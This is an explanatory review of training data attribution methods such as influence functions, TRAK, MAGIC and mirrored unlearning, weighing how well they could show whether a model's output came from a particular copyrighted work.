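Each D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's prediction on one training example has moved from the finished model's prediction. For squared loss, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term penalizes changes to the predictions on the training set. The second rewards a worse fit to z, and the third, which comes from damping, penalizes parameters far from the current ones.

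For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the PBRF and with two kinds of retraining. The table gives the correlations for the change in test loss when one random training example is removed.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
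| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation is based on only 20 removed examples, so the individual figures in the retraining columns mean little. Still, the estimates clearly correlate with the PBRF and have no consistent relationship with either kind of retraining.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. They even consider it better than retraining for debugging a network that stopped training early, because continuing to train the network without an example mostly shows the effect of the extra training.

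The difference matters more for a copyright claimant. Causal derivation concerns a model that never trained on the song, whereas the PBRF starts with a model that did and adjusts it as little as possible to make it fit the song worse, which is closer to unlearning than to retraining. The PBRF also doesn't solve the problem of overdetermination. If the chorus is on 40 pages, the PBRF for one page penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the other 39, so the estimated effect of that page will be small.

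### Making the calculation affordable

According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes about np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples. With a billion parameters, the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. To avoid building it, they used LiSSA, an algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian of a small sample of the data until the result approaches H⁻¹∇f. Zhu and Cangelosi say this often takes thousands of repetitions, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

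The alternative that takes the least computation leaves out the Hessian and scores each example by gradient similarity, the dot product of its gradient with the output's gradient. This is large when a training step on the example would also lower the loss on the output. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two versions. TracIn adds up the dot products over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), weighting each by the size of the training steps at that point. LESS also removes the effect of gradient length so that long answers do not dominate.

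Omitting the curvature (the Hessian) can reverse whether a training example appears to help or hurt. In Koh and Liang's test of a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, the scores without the Hessian implied that every training image of a 7 helped the model recognize a particular 7, but many of those images made the model less likely to recognize it.

TRAK still uses a form of curvature but shortens the gradients first. The method in *TRAK* (2023) is to train several models or collect checkpoints, compute the gradients, project them, and combine the results into scores. The projection multiplies each gradient, a list of p numbers, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of k numbers. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) explains, the method then needs only a k-by-k matrix, built from the shortened gradients, in place of the Hessian. Random projection roughly preserves dot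 products, so shortening the gradients need not change the scores much.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds through mathematical analysis that TRAK's projection from d dimensions to k can shrink the score of a truly influential example by a factor of about k/d. If k is too small, that example may score no higher than unrelated ones. A low TRAK score for the songwriter's page would therefore be weak evidence that the page had no effect.

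TrackStar applies projected gradients to all of a language model's pretraining data, the large general collection it is first trained on. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes using it on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. The researchers stored a projected gradient for every candidate passage, estimated the curvature in one pass over the data, and could then score all the passages against any output. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how pages written by advocates affect language models, treats TrackStar's scores as a measure of relevance and uses a different method to estimate the effect of training.

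K-FAC simplifies the Hessian instead. It ignores interactions between layers and splits each layer's curvature into two smaller matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other the gradients that come back to it during training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. K-FAC stores two matrices with a million entries each. The split is exact only if the incoming signals and the returning gradients are statistically independent, which they generally are not. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each of them, which Deng and colleagues describe as provably more accurate while needing similar computing resources. It also makes damping easy, since λ is added to each measured value.

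Even with a good approximation to the Hessian, calculating influence requires a gradient for every training example. To avoid computing them all, some researchers first shortlist texts that share words with the output. This shortcut selects texts by resemblance, although the method is supposed to measure causation. It would probably miss a cookbook that changed how a model words assembly instructions.

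### Following the training run

Unrolled differentiation follows the training itself, whereas the methods so far, apart from TracIn, mostly work from the end of training. Removing an example changes the steps in which it would have appeared, and each later step passes on part of that change. The method uses the chain rule to trace the change through every step to the final parameters. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, and it accounts for when the example appeared.

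Suppose training on the four numbers starts at θ = 0, and each step subtracts 0.25 times the gradient of the average loss. θ goes to 2, then to 3, and would eventually reach 4. If the 10 had zero weight, θ would go to 0.75 and then to about 1.22. The true effect of removing the 10 after two steps is therefore −1.78, and unrolled differentiation estimates −1.63. If training continues, the true effect approaches −2 and the estimate approaches −1.5, the same value the influence function gave.

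Exact unrolling normally requires storing the parameters from every training step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case where it had been applied to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the typical gradient and curvature stay constant within each. With one segment, it is approximately a damped influence function. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and with the six they used, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function.

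The linear datamodeling score is a standard test of an attribution method's accuracy. Researchers pick many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and calculate the rank correlation between the actual results and those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order. SOURCE scored higher than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on almost every task, on models of up to 120 million parameters. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had taken place in two stages with different data. This matters for the songwriter because developers usually train a chatbot in two stages, which an ordinary influence function cannot separate. They pretrain it on general text, which may include her song, and then train it further on examples of good answers.

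But when Bae and colleagues removed a single example instead of a large subset, the accuracy of every method fell sharply.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated the influence function exactly for much larger models. Their method works backwards through the training run, recomputing intermediate states as needed instead of storing them all. They fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, as in the *LoRIF* experiments.

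When a random 1 percent of an image classifier's training data was removed, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap exists because MAGIC follows the same training run that the test repeats, whereas the other methods were designed to predict an average over runs. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, most noticeably at 20 percent, because its formula still extrapolates in a straight line.

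These results show that the formula itself can work very well in neural networks if the calculation follows the actual training. They don't yet apply to a song in pretraining data, because the Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning, a short stage of training after pretraining that used a few instruction datasets. The method also needs training to be smooth, so that a slight change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect. Standard training often isn't smooth, though developers can usually adapt it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise reports that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe.

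The computing required would be a further obstacle. In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computing for each output as training the model does. For a small image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output. The gap closes when there are many outputs, because most of the computation in TRAK and EK-FAC can be reused. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one MAGIC calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only on the output for which it was made. For a large commercial model, analyzing even one output would take several times as much computing as training the model, and only the developer would have the records needed to repeat the training run.

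### The same data can produce different models

Training twice on the same data produces different models unless both runs use the same seed, the number that sets the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore divide any attribution method's error into two parts: error in predicting the average result of retraining, which better methods can reduce, and variation between runs, which no method can attribute to the data. Fixing the seed removes the second part, but the attribution then applies only to that run.

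*Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead treats the variation as part of what an attribution method should predict. A training set produces a distribution of possible models, and removing an example can change the average output, how much the outputs vary between runs, or the distribution's overall shape, which the Wasserstein distance captures. In one of the paper's small regression experiments, removing one example moved the average most, while removing a different example changed the overall distribution most. The second removal barely affected the average but made the results much less certain.

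For example, suppose every model trained with the song produces the disputed lyric with probability 0.5. Without the song, half of the training runs yield models that produce it with probability 0.9, and the other half yield models that produce it with probability 0.1. The song's average effect is zero, even though it changes the probability by 0.4 in every run.

The same framework may explain the poor results when researchers remove one example at a time. The effect may be real and correctly estimated but tiny compared with the variation between runs. If removing a page lowers the probability of the chorus by 0.01, and that probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the page and 800 without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out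 effect well once enough runs are averaged. Variation between runs may therefore explain some of the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues reported in 2022, since they deleted one example at a time.

It also gives a new reason to trust influence functions in neural networks. The researchers proved that, as training continues, the estimate from unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, as it did with the four numbers. The loss can have more than one minimum, but the training steps must shrink at a suitable rate and the run must settle in a local minimum, where no small change in the parameters lowers the loss. The proof leaves out any change along flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly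 mattered.

The proof shows why the formula can be useful even though its original assumptions fail, but the formula is still inexact. Unrolled differentiation itself extrapolates from a small change in weight, so the gap between −1.5 and −2 remains. Models whose training stops early may also be far from the limit. When Bae and colleagues tested a small language model in 2022, incomplete training was the largest source of the difference between influence functions' estimates and the results of retraining.

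A dispute over a particular lyric concerns the model that produced it, which favours fixing the seed. But the data order set by the seed is arbitrary, and a page might score highly in one order and not in another. *Small edits, large models* therefore ran MAGIC with several seeds, after a pilot for another experiment suggested that scores from a single seed can contain noise that the method's own checks do not reveal. An expert who reported only one seed could be right about that run and still mislead about how much the song generally matters to models trained on the same data.

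## Do influence functions find the training examples that matter?

Researchers have usually tested influence functions on language models by judging whether the highest-scoring training texts look relevant. This is a weak test, because a text can look relevant without having taught the model anything. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead picked something a model could learn, found the sentences likely to teach it, and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. When only the first model learned it, they knew roughly which sentences were responsible and could check whether influence functions identified them.

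Their models followed the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The models had to learn four patterns of English grammar, such as the rule that makes "the boy hurt himself" correct and "the boy hurt herself" wrong, and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact, the researchers removed from the training data every sentence that contained both names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that contained only one of the two, unless that name was very common.

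Removal worked well for grammar but less well for facts. At the two largest training sizes, accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four grammatical patterns. Accuracy on facts that the training text supported fell by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts in one collection of text and 261 in Wikipedia counted as learned by the full model but not by the filtered one. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the main comparison only on questions where removal had made this difference.

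They then ranked about five million training sentences for each question. They scored each training sentence by its influence on "the boy hurt himself" minus its influence on "the boy hurt herself", because using the correct sentence alone would also rank texts highly if they only helped with boys or injuries. The table gives the share of the top ten that came from the right set of sentences, for the largest models and the best of three influence methods.

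| What the model learned | Example | Share of top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | There are few cars (not "all cars") | up to 86% | worse |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? (not "Which ran girls?") | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore (not "I'm playing anymore") | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself (not "herself") | 30% | 100% |
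| Facts, general collection | Warsaw, capital, Poland | 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital, Poland | 26% | worse |

The keyword search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model. It got a perfect score on reflexive pronouns, probably because it only had to find sentences containing "himself". The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25 because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the word "France". BM25 therefore could not distinguish a sentence about both Paris and France from one about France alone. It did much better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence only.

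Even the lowest figure in the table is far above chance. If a hundred sentences out of five million support a fact, ten sentences picked at random will almost never include one of them. In most combinations of pattern, method and training size, the relevant sentences also had higher average influence than the rest. Better estimates of curvature helped. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest.

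An average over many sentences can be reliable even when the ranking of any one sentence is not. A publisher asking whether its whole catalogue shaped a model is therefore in a better position than a songwriter with one song. The songwriter also has no ready-made wrong version of the lyric to subtract, and for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the ranking did not work well without subtracting a wrong version.

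Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per setting, with a single random seed, and all their models were tiny by current standards. Their filters also missed some relevant sentences. They warn that influence functions may point to the wrong data and so lead to "unfair compensation, unwarranted blame" or the removal of useful data.

### Help from unlikely places

Most of the top ten sentences for a fact did not state it. For the Wikipedia models with K-FAC, 66 percent of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent named both. Some had the right relation but the wrong country, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany. About a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these on dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

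Not all of these should count as mistakes. A model that has read "Paris" many times is more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a city, so those sentences may have raised the probability of the answer. The filtered models had also lost many sentences that contained only one of the two names, which may partly explain why they failed. But the scoring rule counted only sentences with both names as hits.

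The same is true of grammar. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it teaches a model that boys go with "his". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by William Dai and others that tested this kind of indirect evidence by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, it set aside the sentences that plainly showed the pattern and removed the most influential of the others. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences did.

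Indirect support is a real finding about how models learn, but it does little to help a copyright claimant, who has to connect her work to particular expression.

### Facts in larger models

Experiments on larger models show a similar gap between the texts that state a fact and the texts with the highest scores. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports a test in which TrackStar searched all the training passages of an 8-billion-parameter model for each of about 5,400 facts. TrackStar's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 51.5 percent of the facts, compared with 84.5 percent for BM25.

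The researchers could not retrain a model this large without each passage, so they gave the finished model one more training step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar's top ten passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's top ten by 0.83. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised it less than the ones TrackStar picked (0.52 points against 0.90).

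This is the best evidence that influence methods find something that keyword search misses. But the test favors gradient methods, because a gradient dot product closely approximates the effect of one small training step. The test also measures what the finished model would learn from a passage now. That may be little if the model already learned the passage thoroughly during training, even though it might never have known the fact without that passage.

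The two kinds of ranking became more similar as models got larger and trained for longer, though they still differed at 8 billion parameters. A method that works well in a small test can also do much worse when there are more candidates. In a test of finding the right sentence among about 300 candidates, TRAK scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. It scored 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

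Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions. At least one of the top 500 documents contained the correct answer for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's.

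Those figures need careful interpretation. The documents were only a sample, so they may not have included the text a model learned from. The larger model also got more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened. The researchers chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and there is no reason to expect a wrong answer to come from a document that contains the right one. On the other hand, some of the documents they found gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, which an English keyword search could easily have missed.

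Ruis and colleagues also asked the models to solve simple mathematical problems. The answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The top 500 did include documents showing how to do that kind of problem, such as computer code for calculating the slope of a line. The same documents tended to be influential for many problems of the same type. If a model writes songs the way these models solved problems, a great many songs will each have a small influence on a typical lyric.

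### How a related text can outrank the source

A text about the same subject can score higher than the text an output came from because an influence score measures a training example's total effect on the output's probability. A lyric's probability depends mostly on general features, such as English, verse, rhyme and the subject of the song, rather than on its distinctive words. Training on thousands of other songs also makes those features more probable.

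A made-up example with two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first number in each gradient stands for country songs in general and the second for one distinctive phrase. The gradient of the disputed lyric is (3, 1). The songwriter's song, which contains the phrase, has the gradient (1, 3), and an unrelated country song has (4, 0). Leaving out curvature, the score is the dot product:

- unrelated song: 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12
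- songwriter's song: 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6

The unrelated song scores twice as high, though it contributed nothing to the phrase. Dividing each score by the length of that song's gradient doesn't help, since the unrelated song still scores higher, 3 to about 1.9.

Subtracting the scores on a paraphrase helps. Suppose an expert writes a paraphrase with the same subject and style but without the phrase, and its gradient is (3, 0). The unrelated song scores 12 on the paraphrase as well, so its difference is zero, while the songwriter's song has a difference of 3. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same method with their wrong sentences, but they tried it only on grammar and facts. Writing a fair paraphrase of a lyric would be harder, and the parties would probably disagree about it.

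Memorization can make the problem worse, because words the model already predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to the gradient. The second number in the lyric's gradient then shrinks, so the general features make up more of the score. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* suggests a similar explanation for why passages stating very common facts appeared less often in TrackStar's top ten.

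Some of that method's results show how hard it is to interpret a high score. The model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died. The highest-scoring passage was a biography of a California professor also named Alemayehu. The biography may have helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia, in which case the score reflects a real but indirect influence. When the model gave Detroit as the place where Cadillac was founded, the highest-scoring passage advertised a podcast about games and comics. The researchers attributed that result to noise.

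### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

If the top-ranked examples matter, changing them should change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples in a fine-tuning dataset by their influence on this behaviour, then selected the top and bottom 2.5 percent. In one example predicted to encourage abstention, the prompt is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines to give one.

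For each test, they retrained the model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. First they deleted the selected examples or doubled their weight, since an influence function is supposed to predict the effects of these changes. The effects were weak and inconsistent. Neither change reliably had a larger effect than the same change to random examples, and sometimes the model moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights gave no clearer pattern.

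Then they kept the questions and rewrote the responses. The model abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when they gave an answer. These effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples. The researchers saw the same contrast when they tried the method on refusals of harmful requests in one of the models.

The ranking found examples where a different response would have changed the model's behaviour. But a claim of causal derivation is about the text as it appeared in training, and the ranking was hardly better than chance on deletion, the test closest to that claim.

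Abstention may be an unusually hard case for deletion because it is a general behavior that a model can learn from many examples. The remaining 97.5 percent of the data may have made up for the deleted examples, which it could not do for a song lyric that appeared in only one place. Ruis and colleagues got a better result from deletion. When they removed influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it, its accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks fell significantly more than when they removed random examples or ones chosen by gradient similarity. The results of deletion are mixed and seem to depend on the task.

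### A failure to find the obvious examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. For harmful responses from the fine-tuned models, they checked whether the training example ranked highest by influence functions was one of the 20.

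With 20 harmless examples in the training data, the influence methods were right at least 82 percent of the time. With about 230, their accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent, below the 8 percent expected from random guessing. A similarity search on the model's internal representations was right about 98 percent of the time. For a response about insider trading, one influence method ranked an example about recycling paper highest, while the similarity search ranked one about identity theft highest.

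There is good reason to think that the 20 harmful examples in this experiment mattered as a group, because Llama 2 complied with 0.48 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and with about 90 percent after fine-tuning on the mixture. The other experiments rest on a weaker assumption, for example that the most influential examples for a sentence expressing anger are other sentences labelled as angry. Similarity search is bound to do well by that standard. As a check, Li and colleagues trained models on only the examples each method had selected, and the examples chosen by similarity produced better models on two of three tasks.

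Their results are weaker evidence about the best current methods, because the tests covered LiSSA, gradient similarity and a fast approximation called DataInf, but not EK-FAC. They argue that in their setting the damping term was so much larger than the curvature that the full formula gave nearly the same answer as gradient similarity. The size of the gradients may also have been a problem. With both its curvature correction and its division by gradient length removed, TrackStar found a supporting passage for only 1.5 percent of facts, down from 51.5 percent. Most of that drop came from removing the division by length, which allowed long, irrelevant passages to rank highest.

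Li and colleagues also give a more basic reason for the failure, which is less convincing. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the model's parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, though only the harmful data made the model dangerous. They infer that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour. But an influence score also depends on the output's gradient, so two parameter shifts of the same size can have very different scores.

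### The argument over fragility

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in image networks of different sizes. For the handwritten digit that was hardest for their network to classify, the correlation was 0.95 in a small network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Results also depended on which image they tested and whether training had included weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small.

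Basu and colleagues then tried ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining was itself unreliable. Training the network a little longer on all the images changed the loss on one test photograph by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, disputed the finding about size. They repeated one of the experiments, on a dataset of 150 flowers, 50 times for each network and found no significant decline as the networks got deeper or wider. They blamed the earlier result on how the estimates had been checked. Like Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues had continued training the finished network instead of starting over, and Epifano and colleagues found that this could move a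 larger network out of the minimum it had reached.

Epifano and colleagues also objected to rank correlation as a measure. It was about 0.85 in two of their networks, but the estimates matched the true changes in loss in only one of them. This means that some of the reassuring results may be wrong too. The estimates also did badly on their larger image networks, as they had for Basu and colleagues. Epifano and colleagues weakened the case against influence functions, but they did not show that the estimates were right.

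Bae and colleagues offer another defense, arguing that the damped formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) even calls the formula exact for that purpose. Research on language models went ahead on this basis. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters and showed that its estimates were about as good as those from much slower calculations. That is a reason to trust the arithmetic, but it does not show that the estimates match the results of retraining.

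### Scores that someone has a reason to change

All these tests assume that everyone involved is honest. If money depends on the scores, some people will want to change them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a party who calculates the influence scores correctly but trains the model to produce the scores they want. On three image datasets, this attack moved a randomly chosen training image to the top of the ranking in 64 to 88 percent of attempts, while reducing the model's accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

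Someone who only tested the model's accuracy would have trouble noticing the change, and Yadav and colleagues say that detecting it would require access to the training process or its records. They also proved that some examples have scores nobody can manipulate, whatever the model. Their targeted attacks worked on simple classifiers built on top of an existing image network, so it's unclear how easily anyone could do this to a large language model. Yadav and colleagues also set out to raise scores, whereas a developer facing a lawsuit would want to lower the score of the claimant's work, though moving other works above it would have much the same effect on a ranking.

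Data providers can also alter their contributions to inflate their payment, and *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, 2024) describes two ways to do this. One exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give high scores to examples unlike the rest of the data, and it requires no access to the model beyond queries.

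## Can unlearning reveal which training examples an output came from?

An influence function predicts how a model would change without a training example, whereas unlearning changes the model itself. Researchers adjust a trained model's parameters until it fits a chosen example badly, then measure whether it has also become worse at producing the disputed output. If the disputed lyric becomes much less probable after the model unlearns the songwriter's song, that is some evidence that the lyric depended on the song.

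The simplest way to unlearn an example is gradient ascent, which is training in reverse: each step shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on that example. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, used it to unlearn one training dataset at a time, which was feasible because they never had more than eight to test. Unlearning each work separately is impractical. For one image model trained on 118,287 photographs, unlearning a single picture takes about two minutes, so working through the whole training set would take more than five months.

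### Unlearning the output instead

In early 2024, two groups got around this by unlearning the output instead, then measuring how much worse the model fitted each training example. This method, called mirrored unlearning, takes one unlearning run per output and two loss measurements per training example, which need much less computing than gradients do. Isonuma and Titov tried it alongside the direct version. It assumes that an example's effect on an output correlates with the output's effect on the example, an assumption Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) named in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*.

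For very small changes, this follows from the influence formula. The score is the product of the output's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example's gradient, and swapping the two gradients does not change it. For larger changes, it is an assumption that researchers must test.

The earlier example with four numbers illustrates both points. The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model predicts their mean, 4. Suppose the output to explain is 8. Its gradient is −8, so unlearning it shifts the prediction by (1/4) × (1/2) × (−8) = −1, from 4 to 3. The table compares the result with that of removing each number and retraining.

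| Training number | Change in its own loss after unlearning the 8 | Change in the loss on the 8 after removing the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +13 | +20 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.6 |
| 2 | −3 | −4.9 |
| 1 | −5 | −7 |

The numbers rank in the same order in both columns, but their scores differ. An influence function gives the 10 a score of 12 in either direction. Mirrored unlearning gives it 13, which is still well below 20, because it measures the loss after the change instead of extrapolating in a straight line.

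Ko and colleagues compared the two directions on real data. In simple classifiers, where training involves almost no randomness, the correlation for single examples was at least 0.97. In a small neural network, the effects of single examples were too small to separate from the variation between training runs, so the researchers compared 30 groups of images instead. They exaggerated the differences between groups by mislabelling anywhere from none to all of the images in each, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. They left a formal proof to future work, so the evidence for the hypothesis in neural networks comes from large groups that they had deliberately made different.

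### Forgetting one picture and keeping the rest

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, developed the reverse method, unlearning the output image, for text-to-image models. Plain gradient ascent failed because a model that unlearns one picture this way also gets worse at unrelated ones. The training images that plain gradient ascent ranked highest mattered no more than images picked at random.

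They needed parameters θ that fit the output ẑ badly and still fit the training images z₁ to zₙ. That means minimizing

−L(ẑ, θ) + [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the output, and the bracket rises if the model gets worse at the training images. In effect, the output becomes a training example with a negative weight. Calculating the bracket at every step would mean going through the entire training set, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, θ₀:

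(n/2) (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates the curvature of the loss from squared gradients. To save memory, they kept only one number per parameter, the average of its squared gradient over the training data. A large number means that the training images are sensitive to that parameter, so moving it incurs a large penalty. The resulting step is

θ = θ₀ + (α/n) F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ₀),

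where α sets the size of the step. If two parameters affect the output equally but one has a Fisher value of 1 and the other 100, the first moves 100 times as far. Wang and colleagues also restricted the changes to a small set of weights that connect the words of a caption to parts of the picture. One step was enough for their main model.

Each training image's score is then the rise in its loss after unlearning, L(z, θ) − L(z, θ₀). If the unlearning step is tiny, the score reduces to an influence function with F in place of the Hessian.

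### Removing 500 photographs out of 118,287

Wang and colleagues checked the rankings with a leave-k-out test on MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs. They generated 110 pictures. For each picture and each attribution method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs, retrained the model from scratch and measured its loss on the picture. The table gives the average rise in loss, in thousandths.

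| How the photographs were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DINO similarity | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Mirrored unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

DINO is an image-recognition network that uses no information about the model under test, so its row shows how well image similarity alone performs. D-TRAK adapts TRAK to diffusion models by using a different loss function, and nobody fully understands why that works so well.

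The loss rose by the same amount whether 500 or 4,000 photographs were removed at random, so that rise probably reflects the ordinary difference between two training runs. Removing the 500 photographs ranked highest by mirrored unlearning raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 at random, nearly half the collection. Removing DINO's top 500 raised it as much as removing about 44,300 at random.

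Mirrored unlearning therefore found sets of photographs that influenced the output. But its lead over D-TRAK was within the margin of error, and the photographs selected by D-TRAK had a larger effect on the pixels of the regenerated picture.

The effect was also fairly specific, as a copyright claimant would need it to be. In one case, the retrained model could no longer produce a particular picture of a bus but still produced other buses much as before. Across 40 pictures, removing more photographs changed the target picture more. It had a smaller effect on pictures with similar captions and no measurable effect on unrelated ones.

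Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the source pictures. For an earlier benchmark, four of them had trained versions of Stable Diffusion further, each on one or a few pictures. The team took images these versions generated and checked whether mirrored unlearning could find the original pictures among 100,000 others. It did about as well as similarity search when the originals showed an object and significantly better when they showed an artist's style. But a short final round of training on one picture gives that picture far more influence than it would have among millions.

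A follow-up, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), replaced the simple Fisher estimate with EK-FAC, and the rises in loss grew to 5.8, 7.1 and 10.7. Ranking the photographs for one picture took 2.28 hours, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the rankings from pictures and captions. The network takes about 19 milliseconds and was nearly as accurate as the original method in the retraining test.

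The fast version ranks photographs using a similarity search that imitates the slower method, including any mistakes, without examining the image model. It predicts only the order of the photographs, so it cannot show whether the first had ten times the effect of the second or almost the same effect. The researchers also applied it to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would have cost too much, so they could confirm only that the fast version agreed with the slow one.

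### The same seed gives nearly the same picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same caption normally produces a different picture each time. If researchers fix this noise by setting the same seed, two models trained separately on the same data will usually produce nearly the same picture, a property known as seed consistency. Without this property, researchers couldn't tell whether a picture changed because of the missing photographs or because of a different random draw. Wang and colleagues note that this test is specific to diffusion models. For a lyric, an expert would have to compare probabilities instead.

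Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, found that seed consistency persisted after they removed a random 40 percent of a training set and retrained from scratch. Given the same seeds, the retrained model produced pictures strikingly similar to the original model's. Most pictures in their example scored between 0.8 and 1 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical.

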